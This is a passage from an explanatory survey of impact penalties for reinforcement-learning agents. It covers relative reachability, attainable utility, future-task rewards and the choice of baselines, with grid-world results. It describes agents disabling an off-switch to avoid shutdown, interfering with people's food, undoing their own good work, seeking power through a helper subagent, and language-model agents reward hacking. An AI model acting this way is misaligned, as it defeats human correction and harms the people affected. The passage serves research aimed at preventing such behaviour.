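The agent then maximises its task reward minus μ times the penalty. With γ = 0.99, a change that takes five steps to undo has a penalty of about 0.05, while a change that nobody can undo has a penalty of 1. The penalty is also 1 if the agent breaks a hundred vases, so once it has broken one, the penalty gives it no reason to spare the rest.

### Counting every state the agent loses

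Relative reachability, which Krakovna and colleagues proposed to solve this problem, takes every possible state into account:

relative reachability = the average, over all states x, of max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

For each state, the agent calculates how much harder that state has become to reach. A state that is no harder to reach adds nothing to the penalty. If the average covered only the baseline state, the formula would reduce to the unreachability penalty, because reach(b, b) is 1.

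As an illustration, take a room with n vases that break and never mend, and set γ = 1. Each vase is whole or broken, so there are 2^n possible arrangements, and at first the agent can reach all of them. After it breaks k vases, it can reach only the 2^(n−k) arrangements in which those k are broken. The share it has lost is

1 − 2^(−k)

| Vases broken | Unreachability | Relative reachability | Added by the last vase |
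|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.875 | 0.125 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.999 | 0.001 |

The relative reachability penalty does increase with the amount of damage, but breaking the first vase adds more to it than breaking all the others together. Suppose μ is 10 and the agent loses 1 point for each vase it walks around. With three vases in its way, it loses 3 points if it spares them all and 8.75 if it breaks them all, so it spares them. With twelve vases, it loses 12 points if it spares them all and just under 10 if it breaks them all, so it breaks every one. Their owner would presumably want the agent to be more careful with twelve vases than with three.

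The steep fall in the penalty per vase comes from how the designer describes the room. If ten vases are interchangeable, the designer might record only how many are broken. That gives 11 states, and each broken vase removes one of them, so each adds about 0.09 to the penalty. The designer may not realise that the description also determines how the penalty grows.

The formula compares states one by one, so new options cannot make up for lost ones. Krakovna and colleagues contrast it with empowerment, a measure of how much control an agent has over its future states. If an agent destroys one object and puts another in its place, its empowerment may stay the same, in which case a penalty on lost empowerment would be zero. Relative reachability would still penalize the destruction. Their two-vase example compares a room where one vase is broken with a room where the other is broken. The agent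 can reach two arrangements from either room, but the penalty is still 0.25 because one arrangement reachable from each room cannot be reached from the other.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the measures on the box-pushing grid described earlier, where both ways of pushing the box make the starting state unreachable. They tried eight penalty strengths for each measure and kept the best. Scores ran from 0, for pushing the box into the corner, to 1, for taking the safe route. An agent with the unreachability penalty scored 0, the same as an agent with no penalty, and changing the baseline did not help. Agents with relative reachability scored close to 1.

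The main practical obstacle is the amount of calculation, because the exact measure requires calculating how reachable every state is from every other. A room with 20 vases has over a million arrangements, which gives about a trillion pairs. Krakovna and colleagues suggest using a set of representative states instead. For large worlds, they also propose a version that gives the agent partial credit for reaching a state similar to the target. Somebody then has to define "similar", which is the problem Armstrong's bucket of water raised.

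### Goals instead of states

A goal can depend on more than reaching one state. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation*, therefore replaced the list of states with a list of auxiliary goals, each with its own reward function. Let Q_i(s, a) be the highest total the agent could expect on goal i if it takes action a in state s and then pursues that goal as well as possible. The penalty for the action is

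Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, do nothing)| ÷ Σ Q_i(s, do nothing)

The numerator adds up how much the action changes the agent's prospects on each goal. Dividing by the denominator expresses that total as a share of what the agent could have achieved by waiting, so the units of the rewards don't matter. In the earlier example, a robot could earn 20 points by arranging flowers in a vase or 20 by sweeping the floor. Breaking the vase lowers its prospects by 20 on the first goal and by 0 on the second, so the penalty is 20 ÷ (20 + 20) = 0.5.

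Krakovna and colleagues write relative reachability and attainable utility in one general form:

penalty = Σ w_i × f(V_i(b) − V_i(s))

V_i is the best value the agent can get from source i, w_i is the weight of that source, and f determines which differences count. In relative reachability, each source is the reachability of one state, and f counts only losses. In attainable utility, each source is a goal, and f counts the size of the change in either direction. Attainable utility becomes relative reachability if there is one goal for each state, with a reward of 1 for arriving there, and f counts only losses.

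Turner and colleagues generated their goals at random, giving every state a reward between 0 and 1. None of the goals was about avoiding damage, but five were enough to make the agent push the box safely. They conclude that an agent's abilities to achieve different goals tend to increase or decrease together. For example, a box stuck in a corner makes it harder to do well on any goal that gives high rewards to states with the box elsewhere.

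### Counting only losses, or every change

Turner and colleagues penalise an agent even for improving its prospects, because the people in charge must be able to correct the agent, and it can improve its prospects by preventing correction.

They tested this with an off-switch. Unless the agent disables the switch, the episode ends after two steps, before the agent can reach its goal. The designers want the agent to accept being switched off. If it does nothing, it will soon be unable to pursue any goal. Disabling the switch brings only gains by comparison, so a penalty on losses is zero. The agent with relative reachability disabled the switch, as did the agent with a version of attainable utility that counted only losses. The agent with the full version, which also counts gains, left the switch alone.

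Krakovna and colleagues found the same difference when they compared the agent's state with the state that would have resulted had it done nothing. With either measure, agents disabled the switch if only losses counted and left it alone if all changes counted. The result therefore depends on the choice of f and is the same whether the measure uses states or goals.

The agent also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary goal is to stay switched on, which earns 1 point per step, and γ is 0.996. An agent that disables the switch now can expect 250 points. An agent that waits can expect 249, because it can still disable the switch at the next step. The difference is only 1, although the real choice is between staying on indefinitely and being switched off almost at once. Turner and colleagues' simplest agent made this one-step comparison and disabled the switch. The agent that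 passed the test had a perfect model of the grid and compared outcomes nine steps ahead. The result also depends on how the shutdown works. Krakovna and colleagues note that the difference does not appear in another test, where an interruption freezes the agent in place but does not end the episode.

Penalising gains in options as well as losses discourages an agent from making improvements. If a robot mends a broken vase that nobody else could repair, it doubles the number of arrangements it can reach, and the penalty is as large as the one for breaking the vase. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that penalising all changes can impede desirable change more than penalising only losses does. A designer therefore has to choose between penalising only losses, which may leave an agent that resists being switched off, and penalising gains too, which makes the agent hesitate to repair things.

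### Rewarding the ability to do future tasks

In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues derived a similar measure from an assumption about what people will want next. After its current task, the agent will get a second task in the same environment, which is to reach some goal state. The agent earns an extra reward for being able to do this:

extra reward = μ × D × Σ F(i) × reach(s, g_i)

F(i) is the probability that the next task is i, and g_i is that task's goal state. D is 1 if the current task has finished. Otherwise it is 1 − γ, which the method treats as the chance that the task will end at each step. In the experiments, every state was equally likely to be the next goal.

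If the only possible future task is to return to the starting state, the extra reward is simply a bonus for reversibility. With many possible tasks, the agent also has reasons to preserve states other than the one it started from. The full version gives no credit for tasks that would have become impossible anyway. It does so by replacing reach(s, g_i) with the smaller of reach(s, g_i) and reach(b, g_i). If the outcomes of actions are certain, this gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, because

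reach(b, x) − min(reach(b, x), reach(s, x)) = max(reach(b, x) − reach(s, x), 0)

The future tasks method adds a justification more than a new measure. It also clarifies what the designer has to specify. It is easier to discuss which tasks people might want next than which states of the world deserve weight.

Krakovna and colleagues tested the method on four grids. In Vase, a vase stands on the shortest path. Box is the box-pushing grid again. In the two Soko-coin grids, the agent has to collect two or three coins, with the same number of boxes in the way. Coins disappear when the agent collects them, so the task itself is irreversible. Pushing boxes against walls saves time. The table shows the average number of side effects per episode.

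| Extra reward | Vase | Box | Soko-coin, 2 boxes | Soko-coin, 3 boxes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future tasks, exact | 0 | 0 | 0 | ran out of memory |
| Future tasks, approximate | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The reversibility bonus worked only in the Vase grid, where the agent could finish without doing anything irreversible. In the other grids, as with the omelette, the agent lost the bonus whatever it did, so it took the quickest route.

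The exact method caused no side effects, but it ran out of memory with only three boxes. The approximate method used a small neural network to estimate how easily the agent could reach ten sampled states. It prevented roughly two-thirds to nine-tenths of the side effects. A 12 per cent failure rate might be acceptable for replaceable objects, but not for a dead potter's only surviving vase.

### Tests in larger worlds

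*SafeLife 1.0* (Wainwright and Eckersley, 2019) introduced a harder set of tests, partly because neither relative reachability nor attainable utility was ready for large, changing environments. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which each cell of a grid lives or dies depending on how many of its neighbours are alive. The agent earns points for building grey patterns or removing red ones. Green patterns don't affect the reward, and researchers measure side effects by how much the agent disturbs them. A small disturbance can spread across the grid long after the agent has moved on.

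In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) applied attainable utility to four SafeLife tasks. SafeLife has billions of states, so assigning each one a random reward was impractical. Instead, they had an agent explore at random for 100,000 steps, trained a network to compress what it saw into a single number, and used that number as the reward for one auxiliary goal. The table compares an agent penalized using this goal with one that had no penalty.

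| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Task reward compared with no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, fewer green cells | 28% | higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | lower |
| Build patterns while new cells appear at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove red cells | about 75% | about the same |

These results are encouraging because nobody told the agent to protect green cells. However, a much simpler penalty for how much the grid had changed from its starting state prevented more side effects in two of the tasks where the grid was otherwise static. Agents with the simpler penalty earned less reward, and usually earned none when new cells appeared at random. Turner and colleagues attribute the advantage of attainable utility to the fact that it only lightly penalizes changes the agent can easily undo, such as moving a crate.

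They prove a bound that supports this explanation. If two states are at most k steps apart in either direction and rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving from one state to the other changes the agent's prospects on any goal by at most (1 − γ^k) ÷ (1 − γ). With γ = 0.97, as in the SafeLife tests, the bound is 2.9 for a change the agent can undo in three steps, compared with about 33 for any change.

A single auxiliary goal was enough in SafeLife, and using more than two made the results worse, although one of the small grids needed about five. Turner and colleagues did not expect this and could not fully explain it. In the main comparison, they tested the agents on the boards used for training. When every episode had a new board, agents with the penalty still caused fewer side effects than agents without it, but more than they had caused on familiar boards.

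The underlying problem remains in recent tests with language models. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) runs such agents on the original safety grids and reports an average visible score of 32.3 and a hidden score of 22.8 on the box-pushing grid. The 9.5-point gap is close to the 10 points the original test deducts for a box in a corner, so the agents probably pushed the box into a corner in most runs.

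*Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) poses the same kind of problem as an office task. An agent has to migrate a database and can overwrite the schema, the plan of how the data are organised, in a single step. Doing so earns 2 extra points for speed but loses 10 hidden points because it irreversibly destroys data. A person can see at once which choice resembles breaking the vase, but calculating it from reachability would be much harder because a real database has far more states than any of the grids. *Small agents should know what their tools do* notes that researchers have mostly studied this question for language-model agents by evaluating their behaviour, whereas the penalties above change what an agent learns to do.

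### How much each option should count

All these measures need weights, and equal weights ignore differences in importance, as in the example of the widow's bath water. Suppose a room contains an heirloom and a paper cup, and neither can be repaired. Each is either intact or broken, so the room has four possible states. Breaking either object makes two of them unreachable, for a relative reachability penalty of 0.5. If states with the heirloom intact get four times the weight of states with it broken, the penalty for breaking the heirloom rises to 0.8, while the penalty for crushing the cup remains 0.5.

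Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning such weights from human feedback, and later suggest the same for the probabilities of future tasks. An agent could also infer the weights from what people have left intact, as Krakovna suggested in the discussion of Armstrong's bucket. The penalty would still protect an object that has just arrived, though less strongly.

With attainable utility, the designer can choose auxiliary goals that matter in the setting. Turner and colleagues imagine training a factory robot to handle vases, then to clean, then to make products with the equipment. When the robot gets a more ambitious task, these three earlier tasks become its auxiliary goals. Anything that makes them harder or easier affects the penalty, so the designer does not have to list every way of damaging the equipment.

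The designer also has to choose μ, the strength of the whole penalty. The agent does damage if μ is too low and does nothing if it is too high. At high settings, for example, the SafeLife agent stopped moving. In the 2019 grids, finishing the task ended the episode, so the agent could no longer pursue any auxiliary goal, and finishing therefore had a penalty of exactly 1. The reward for finishing was also 1, so with μ above 1 the agent never finished.

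One way to set μ is to start with a very high value and lower it until the agent becomes useful. Naiff and Goel point out that this works only if the agent becomes useful before it becomes dangerous. They add that people may misjudge when an agent has become dangerous, because the agent may foresee long-term effects that people do not. If a designer sets μ too low in Alice's house, the vase may be lost irreversibly, whereas a simulation can be restarted.

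Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, adjust the penalty's strength automatically, raising it after an undesirable outcome and lowering it after an acceptable one. Their penalty, inspired by attainable utility, adds up the differences between each overseer's score for an action and its score for a cautious default. On software tasks and text-based games, the rate of undesirable outcomes closely matched the user's target. This is useful for frequent, minor harms, but it gives less protection to a unique object because the agent becomes more cautious only after something has gone wrong.

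### Whose options count

Every measure so far concerns what the agent itself can reach or achieve. People's options can change in quite different ways.

Suppose a robot locks Alice's vase in a cupboard and keeps the only key. The robot can still bring about every arrangement of the room, so with γ = 1 its relative reachability penalty is zero, even though Alice can no longer use her vase. The penalty also discourages the robot from giving her the key, because she might not give it back, which would reduce the robot's own options. The measure can also err in the opposite direction, since a robot that cannot glue china would treat a cracked bowl as permanently lost even if Alice could mend it in ten minutes.

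The first error becomes more serious as agents become more capable. Naiff and Goel argue that a sufficiently powerful agent can make large changes and still be able to reach almost any state. An agent that controlled all the factories in a country could replace nearly everything it destroyed. A penalty on lost options would hardly restrain such an agent, and it would give a weaker agent a reason to value control. Turner (2022) proves in *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* that in a range of situations, most reward functions already have optimal policies that keep the agent's options open and avoid shutdown. Adding a reward for open options pushes an agent further in that direction.

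Penalising gains as well as losses is meant to prevent this. But Naiff and Goel describe a loophole that Stuart Armstrong identified. An agent that must not increase its own abilities can build a second agent, whose abilities do not count in the first agent's penalty, and let it act freely. The loophole does not help an agent that only has to avoid losing abilities, but such an agent has no limit on gaining them.

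Another approach is to count other people's prospects directly. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, have the agent consider who will use the environment after it has finished. When the agent's task ends in state s, it receives an additional reward:

γ × α × Σ P(V) × V(s)

Each V describes how well somebody could do starting from s, and P(V) is the probability that V is correct. The "caring coefficient" α sets how much others count compared with the agent's own reward. If α is 0, the agent ignores them. The future tasks reward, without discounting or a baseline, is the special case in which the later user is the agent itself.

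The researchers tested the idea in a grid where two agents each had to build a box in a factory with only one key. In one experiment, both agents acted at the same time, and the first agent used a version of the formula that counts the other agent's rewards during the task.

| Caring coefficient | First agent's reward | Second agent's reward | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
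| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

When the first agent ignored the second, it left with the key. Returning the key lowered the first agent's score by 1 point and raised the second's by 90, so caring about the second agent one-ninetieth as much as about itself was enough to make the first agent return it. When the first agent cared more about the second than about itself, it let the second use the key first, which only moved 8 points from the first agent to the second. The key is like the one to Alice's cupboard, and here the agent returns it because its reward includes the other agent's prospects.

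The formula also gives the agent a reason to help people in ways they did not request. Alamdari and colleagues offer a variant that replaces V(s) with the smaller of V(s) and its value in the starting state, so the agent gets no credit for improving anyone's prospects. Another variant considers only the worst case. In an example where several agents want to play with a doll, an agent using the original formula leaves the doll close to most of the others. With the worst-case variant, it minimises the distance to whoever is farthest away. With the no-credit variant, it leaves the doll where it found it, because moving it would make things worse for one agent.

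In another example, one agent's garden lies on the shortest path to an exit. An agent that doesn't care about the owner walks through the garden, while one that cares a little goes around it. An agent that cares ten times as much about the owner as about itself builds a fence, losing 50 points, and a third agent then has to take the longer path too. So measuring other people's options instead of the agent's own does not settle whose prospects should come first. Alamdari and colleagues note that different people's rewards may be on very different scales, and that it is difficult to choose coefficients that correct for this. A follow-up, *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (2024), links the approach to the wider problem of serving people with different values.

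The method also needs a realistic set of descriptions V. The paper does not explain how to obtain one, though it suggests that an agent might learn the descriptions by observing the environment over time, by simulation or by asking many people. Some could come from Alice's room, where the intact vase is evidence of what she would lose. An agent that gets the descriptions wrong may believe it is protecting people's options when it is not. If the agent expects the others to do badly after it finishes, it can also have a reason never to finish, since the additional reward arrives only at the end.

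## Choosing the default that an action is compared with

Relative reachability and attainable utility both compare the state an agent has reached with a baseline state, but neither specifies what the baseline should be. The agent's starting state would work if only the agent ever changed the world. But in a real house, people eat meals, milk goes off and doors blow shut while a robot works. With the wrong baseline, a penalty can count changes the robot did not cause, or miss changes it did.

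Researchers have mostly used three baselines. The starting-state baseline is the world as the agent found it. The inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had done nothing since the start. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had skipped only its last action. Each has a fault that shows up in a small test case.

### The starting state and the diner's sushi

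In a test called Sushi, a conveyor belt moves a dish of sushi one square after each of the agent's actions, and a hungry person eats the sushi if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for reaching a goal square, which takes the same number of steps whether it leaves the dish alone or pushes it off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues scored agents from 0, for taking the person's food, to 1, for leaving it. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8.

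Agents scored 0 when relative reachability or attainable utility was measured from the starting state. Eating is irreversible, so once the person has eaten, the agent can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi. The penalty is as large as if the agent had thrown the food away. The agent can avoid this penalty by stopping the person from eating, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference. The robot that broke the toy train to keep it in one place had the same fault. A note in the AXRP transcript gives Krakovna's warning that a more capable agent with this fault may have an incentive to take control of its surroundings, to keep them stable and prevent people from using up options.

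The plain unreachability penalty, which depends only on how easily the agent can return to the baseline, passed this test by accident. The belt moves in one direction, so the agent can never return to the exact starting state, and the penalty stays at its maximum of 1. *Designing agent incentives to avoid side effects*, a post on DeepMind's safety research blog, points out that it then acts only as a fixed penalty for each step. On AXRP, Krakovna called the result an artefact of the grid and said she would have expected this penalty to cause interference.

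For example, suppose Alice has a sandwich on her plate, and a robot tidying the kitchen around her can put back everything it moves. The penalty stays near 0 until she eats the sandwich, then jumps to 1 permanently. The robot can prevent the jump by taking the sandwich away.

### Never having acted and the rescued vase

With the inaction baseline, the person eats the sushi in the comparison world too, so the meal adds nothing to the penalty. Every penalty that Krakovna and colleagues tried with this baseline scored close to 1 on Sushi.

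Armstrong and Levinstein's penalty compared the world with one in which nobody ever switched the AI on, while later work usually uses a default in which the agent is present but idle. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, note that these defaults can differ because an agent's mere presence can affect its surroundings. For example, an idle robot can block a doorway.

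This baseline has a different fault. It can lead the agent to undo an effect of its own earlier action, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. In a second test, the belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off. With many of the penalties, the agent took the vase off, collected the points, and then put it back on the belt to break.

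The agent puts the vase back because the vase breaks in the comparison world. Suppose the agent, holding a whole vase, would need four steps to reach that world. With γ = 0.99, the unreachability penalty is 1 − 0.99^4, or about 0.04, at every step. That is small, but the agent already has its 50 points and loses no points by moving, so it does better by putting the vase back. Without discounting, the penalty is 0 because the agent could still break the vase later, so it leaves the vase alone. The agent also left the vase alone for this reason under undiscounted relative reachability when the measure counted only losses. When the measure counted gains as well, the agent put the vase back, since a whole vase gives it options that the comparison world lacks.

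This happens partly because the agent is rewarded for rescuing the vase and not for the vase staying whole. In Krakovna's first version of the test, the agent kept putting the vase back and rescuing it again for more points. She stopped this by arranging the grid so that the agent couldn't catch up with the vase a second time.

But real tasks also have good consequences that nobody thinks to reward. Daniel Filan, who hosts AXRP, gave the example of an AI system that finds a cure for cancer. The baseline world has no cure, so the patients' longer lives count as a deviation from it. Krakovna agreed that it would be difficult to specify all such consequences in the reward.

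### Skipping only the last action

The stepwise baseline, which Turner and colleagues introduced, removes the reason for offsetting. When the agent takes the vase off the belt, it receives one penalty for the difference between the vase being off the belt and still being on it. At the next step, the vase is off the belt in both the actual world and the comparison world, so leaving it there adds no penalty.

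However, a comparison after a single step misses delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later. By the time it breaks, skipping the latest action would not have saved it, so the comparison again shows no difference. Researchers therefore add inaction rollouts, in which the agent simulates doing nothing from both the state after its action and the state after skipping it, then compares what follows.

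Turner and colleagues compare the two simulations at one later moment, so their comparison leaves out anything that happens afterward. Krakovna and colleagues compare them at every later moment, weighting the moment k steps ahead by (1 − γ)γ^k. If the vase would break after two steps, the moments at which it is broken have a total weight of γ², which is 0.98 when γ is 0.99. If it would break after 200 steps, their total weight would be only 0.13.

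The table shows how the baselines and measures performed on Sushi, the vase test and the box-pushing grid. "Passes" means a score near 1, and "fails" means a score of 0.

| Baseline | Measure | Sushi | Vase on belt | Box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting state | Unreachability | passes | passes | fails |
| Starting state | Relative reachability or attainable utility | fails | passes | passes |
| Inaction | Unreachability | passes | passes only without discounting | fails |
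| Inaction | Relative reachability, losses only | passes | passes only without discounting | passes |
| Inaction | Attainable utility, losses only | passes | passes sometimes | passes |
| Inaction | Either of these two, all changes | passes | fails | passes |
| Stepwise inaction | Unreachability | passes | passes | fails |
| Stepwise inaction | Relative reachability or attainable utility | passes | passes | passes |

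Undiscounted relative reachability that counts only losses was the one penalty that reliably passed all three tests with the inaction baseline. With this combination, however, the agent disabled the off-switch in the test described earlier. The agent left the switch alone under every penalty with the starting-state baseline, probably because disabling it is irreversible. Krakovna concluded at the time that the stepwise baseline was clearly better than the inaction baseline.

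### The open door

Two years later, Krakovna and colleagues described a case that the stepwise baseline handles badly. An agent must open the front door to leave the house and go to a shop. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. The rollout predicts this when the agent opens the door, and the agent incurs the penalty then. One step later, the comparison world also has an open door and a vase that is about to fall, so the agent gains nothing by closing the door.

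Suppose the broken vase adds 5 points to the penalty, and closing the door takes time worth 1 point. With the stepwise baseline, the agent loses 5 points by leaving the door open and 6 by closing it. With the inaction baseline, in which the door was never opened, it loses 5 points by leaving the door open and 1 by closing it.

Krakovna gives a more serious case in a forum post, *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures* (2020, posted as Vika). A car accelerates towards its destination and will keep its speed if it does nothing. A pedestrian is crossing ahead at a red light. The car incurs the penalty for hitting the pedestrian when it accelerates, so the penalty gives it no reason to brake afterwards.

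Closing the door and putting the vase back on the belt are both offsetting. But the agent opened the door only to get to the shop, whereas it took the vase off the belt in order to save it. The stepwise baseline gives the agent no incentive for either kind of offsetting, and the inaction baseline can encourage both. Krakovna now prefers something closer to the inaction baseline and would rely on the task reward to prevent the bad kind. For example, the designer could reward the agent at every step when the vase is whole, instead of once for rescuing it.

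Lindner and colleagues raise three objections to this solution. A reward large enough to stop the agent from undoing its work might also make it ignore the side effects of staying in the rewarded states. Many tasks have no finished state to reward, because the agent earns its reward gradually. And an agent that continues to earn points after finishing has a reason to avoid shutdown. The last objection seems the most serious, because the agent then has a motive to disable the off-switch even if the penalty doesn't create one.

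Another solution, from Krakovna's post, is to restart the comparison whenever the agent earns a reward. After the rescue, the comparison world would begin with the vase intact and off the belt, so the agent would have nothing to offset. This works only if rewards are rare. If the agent also earned a point for each step towards the shop, the comparison would restart with the door open, and the original problem would return.

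Lindner and colleagues suggest using a causal diagram of the agent and its environment to identify which effects follow from reaching the agent's goal. The agent would leave those effects alone and could offset any others. For example, an open door is not a result of having bought the shopping, so the agent could close it. The method requires such a diagram, and extending the method to tasks without a goal state is an open problem.

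### A formal test for interference

Krakovna and colleagues' 2020 paper also defines interference precisely. Take away the task reward, so that the agent receives only the extra reward for keeping future tasks possible. Let W(π) be the expected discounted total of this extra reward when the agent follows policy π from the start, and let π′ be the baseline policy, such as doing nothing. The agent has an interference incentive if there is any policy π for which

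W(π) > W(π′)

In other words, an agent with no task should not be able to do better than the default.

The paper's smallest example has two states, which we can think of as Alice's sandwich being whole (state 0) or eaten (state 1). If the robot does nothing, Alice eats the sandwich, and nobody can bring it back. The robot can keep the sandwich whole by withholding it from Alice. Its next task will need either a whole sandwich, with probability F(0), or an empty plate, with probability F(1).

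If Alice has eaten, the robot can do the plate task at once and can never do the sandwich task, so its options are worth F(1). If the robot has withheld the sandwich, it can do the sandwich task at once and the plate task after a delay of one step, so its options are worth F(0) + γF(1). Interference therefore pays when

F(0) > (1 − γ)F(1)

With γ = 0.99 and equally likely tasks, the options are worth 0.995 if the robot withholds the sandwich and 0.5 if it doesn't. The robot has an incentive to withhold it unless the plate task is at least 100 times as likely as the sandwich task. As with the wild valley, waiting keeps both options open, and here the only drawback is a short delay.

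The full version of the future tasks method, described earlier, removes this incentive. It adds an imaginary reference agent that has followed the baseline policy since the start, and the real agent gets credit for a future task only once both agents have reached its goal. If they need n and n′ steps, the credit is

γ^max(n, n′)

In the example, the reference agent lets Alice eat the sandwich and can never do the sandwich task, so the robot gets no credit for that task. The plate task contributes 0.5 if the robot also lets her eat and 0.495 if it withholds the sandwich, so the robot no longer gains by withholding it.

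The proof for deterministic worlds, where each action has only one possible result, extends this reasoning to all tasks. The larger of n and n′ is at least n′, so the agent's credit for a task cannot exceed γ^n′. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the same state as the reference agent, so it earns this maximum. Since this holds for every task at every step, no other policy can earn a higher total.

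The researchers tested this on a version of Sushi in which interfering takes longer than going straight to the goal. The exact method interfered once per episode without the reference agent and never with it. For the neural-network version, adding the reference agent reduced the average from 0.64 interferences per episode to 0.05. It did not change the number of side effects in any of the other grids.

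The definition covers only an agent without a task. An agent with a task has to depart from the baseline, and the theorem does not show which departure the agent will choose. Filan raised this gap on AXRP, and Krakovna said she had no satisfying answer.

### When chance affects the comparison

The proof does not extend to worlds with random events. Krakovna and colleagues imagine a robot standing idle in a room where someone has a 10 per cent chance of coming in and knocking over a vase. The robot should not interfere with that person, and it should not break the vase in the other 90 per cent of cases.

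The reference agent doesn't guarantee this, because it and the real agent can have different luck. Suppose the future task needs a whole vase, and ignore delays. If the robot does nothing, the vase in its own world and the vase in the reference agent's world each survive with probability 0.9, independently, so both survive with probability 0.81. If the robot first locks its vase away, only the reference agent's vase is at risk, so the robot gains by interfering because the probability that both survive rises to 0.9.

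The paper suggests fixing the random seed, the number from which a simulator generates its chance events, so that both agents face the same events. The two vases would then both survive, with probability 0.9, or both break, so locking one away would gain nothing. This can be done in a simulator, but a designer can't fix a seed for the real world.

Lindner and colleagues take up a different suggestion, made by Armstrong and Levinstein, to compare the probabilities of outcomes instead of two particular courses of events. They are concerned with chaotic systems such as the weather, where even a small movement eventually leads to a different state of the world. If the penalty compares particular worlds, almost every action seems to have a large impact. The agent then does nothing, unless the designer makes the penalty so weak that it may not prevent real harm. Comparing probabilities would help,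 because a robot that crosses a room may change next month's weather without noticeably changing the chance of a hurricane.

Yet this comparison would fail in the room with the vase, because a robot could keep everyone out and break the vase itself one time in ten without changing the probability that it ends up broken. Judging who caused the breakage requires comparing particular events, instead of the average over many events that is needed to cope with the weather.

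### What counts as doing nothing

An agent in a grid does nothing by staying where it is, but a moving car keeps moving when its driving system does nothing. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a motorway will probably crash in that case. The inaction baseline can have the same problem, because a human driver may hand over control while the car is moving.

If the default outcome is a crash, almost anything else the agent does looks harmless by comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point would lead to a crash. The agent would incur no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also spill in the crash. Rollouts cause a related problem for a robot considering a jump. The simulation assumes that the robot does nothing once it is in the air, so the robot cannot take its landing into account.

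A designer could use a safe default such as following the road, but would need a different default for each kind of work. In the comments on Krakovna's post, Turner suggests training a "dumber" policy to represent normal behaviour. Turner also likes comparing each outcome with the current state, but says this gives the agent a strong incentive to avoid shutdown. The agent can still avoid shutdown in the current state, so letting it happen would count as a large change.

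Krakovna noted on AXRP that the longer an agent runs, the less the present world resembles one in which it never acted, so that world becomes less relevant as a comparison. Suppose a robot has watered Alice's houseplant for two years. Without the robot, she might have watered the plant herself, but she no longer checks it, so it will die if the robot stops today. With the stepwise baseline, the dead plant is the default, so the robot incurs no penalty for letting it die. If the penalty counts gains as well as losses, the robot is penalized for watering it.

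Krakovna thinks the baseline represents what happens by default, whether or not it should happen, so a bad outcome that would have occurred without the agent is not one of its side effects. This is reasonable for a robot just passing through the room. It fits badly once Alice relies on the robot, because she behaves differently when she has it.

An inaction baseline also does not distinguish people's choices from accidents. Alice eating her sandwich and a toddler knocking over her vase are both part of the default. The penalty gives the robot no reason to prevent either, although Alice would want it to save the vase.

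### Would inferring preferences also cause interference?

A robot that had inferred what Alice wants could treat the sandwich and the vase differently. But in their first paper, Krakovna and colleagues expected Reward Learning by Simulating the Past (RLSP) to cause interference too, because they thought it used the starting state as a baseline.

Shah has explained that the team did not run RLSP on the tests for relative reachability because nobody in those worlds has been acting on their preferences before the agent arrives. In Sushi, for example, a programmer placed the dish, the belt and the person on the grid. Shah expected RLSP to fail there but thought this was acceptable, because the method relies on people having already acted on their preferences, as they have in the real world. Shah expected a variant of RLSP with good features and a good model of the world to solve most of the tests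 if they were made more realistic. In a real restaurant, for instance, stacks of empty plates would be evidence that people come there to eat.

Two of Shah and colleagues' own tests, the toy train and the hard battery test, partly support this answer, because RLSP passed both and a robot that tried only to preserve the starting state did not.

However, nobody in those rooms was about to use something up when the robot arrived. If Alice had just put a plate of sushi on her table, RLSP could mistakenly infer that she wants it to stay there, as with the packed boxes in her living room. The robot would then have a reason to stop her from eating it. So Krakovna's concern seems justified for the existing algorithm when people have prepared something but not yet used it.

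## Recognising when people want a change to be permanent

Alice puts sushi on her table to eat it, so she doesn't regard the empty plate as a loss. People want some other changes to be permanent, and would object if anybody could reverse them. A robot therefore needs to know whether Alice merely tolerates a change's permanence, is indifferent to it, or wants it.

To tell whether someone wants a change to be permanent, it helps to imagine offering them a free and perfect undo. A patient who has lost a leg to surgery would gladly accept, if the leg came back healthy. Someone who has scrambled an egg wouldn't care either way. Someone who has shredded old bank statements would refuse, because statements that anyone can restore are no safer than whole ones.

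Many shoppers treat permanence as a drawback. *Decisions and Revisions* (Gilbert and Ebert, 2002) notes that many people pay more at shops that readily take goods back. A customer who goes to a discount shop where all sales are final puts up with the finality to save money. The paper also describes people who were close to indifferent. Students on a photography course gave up one of two prints they had made. Some students gave it up for good, while others had a few days to change their minds. When later asked how they felt about this, on a scale from 1 (glad to be in their own group) to 9 (wishing they were in the other), the two groups averaged 4.58 and 4.75, so neither seemed to mind its arrangement.

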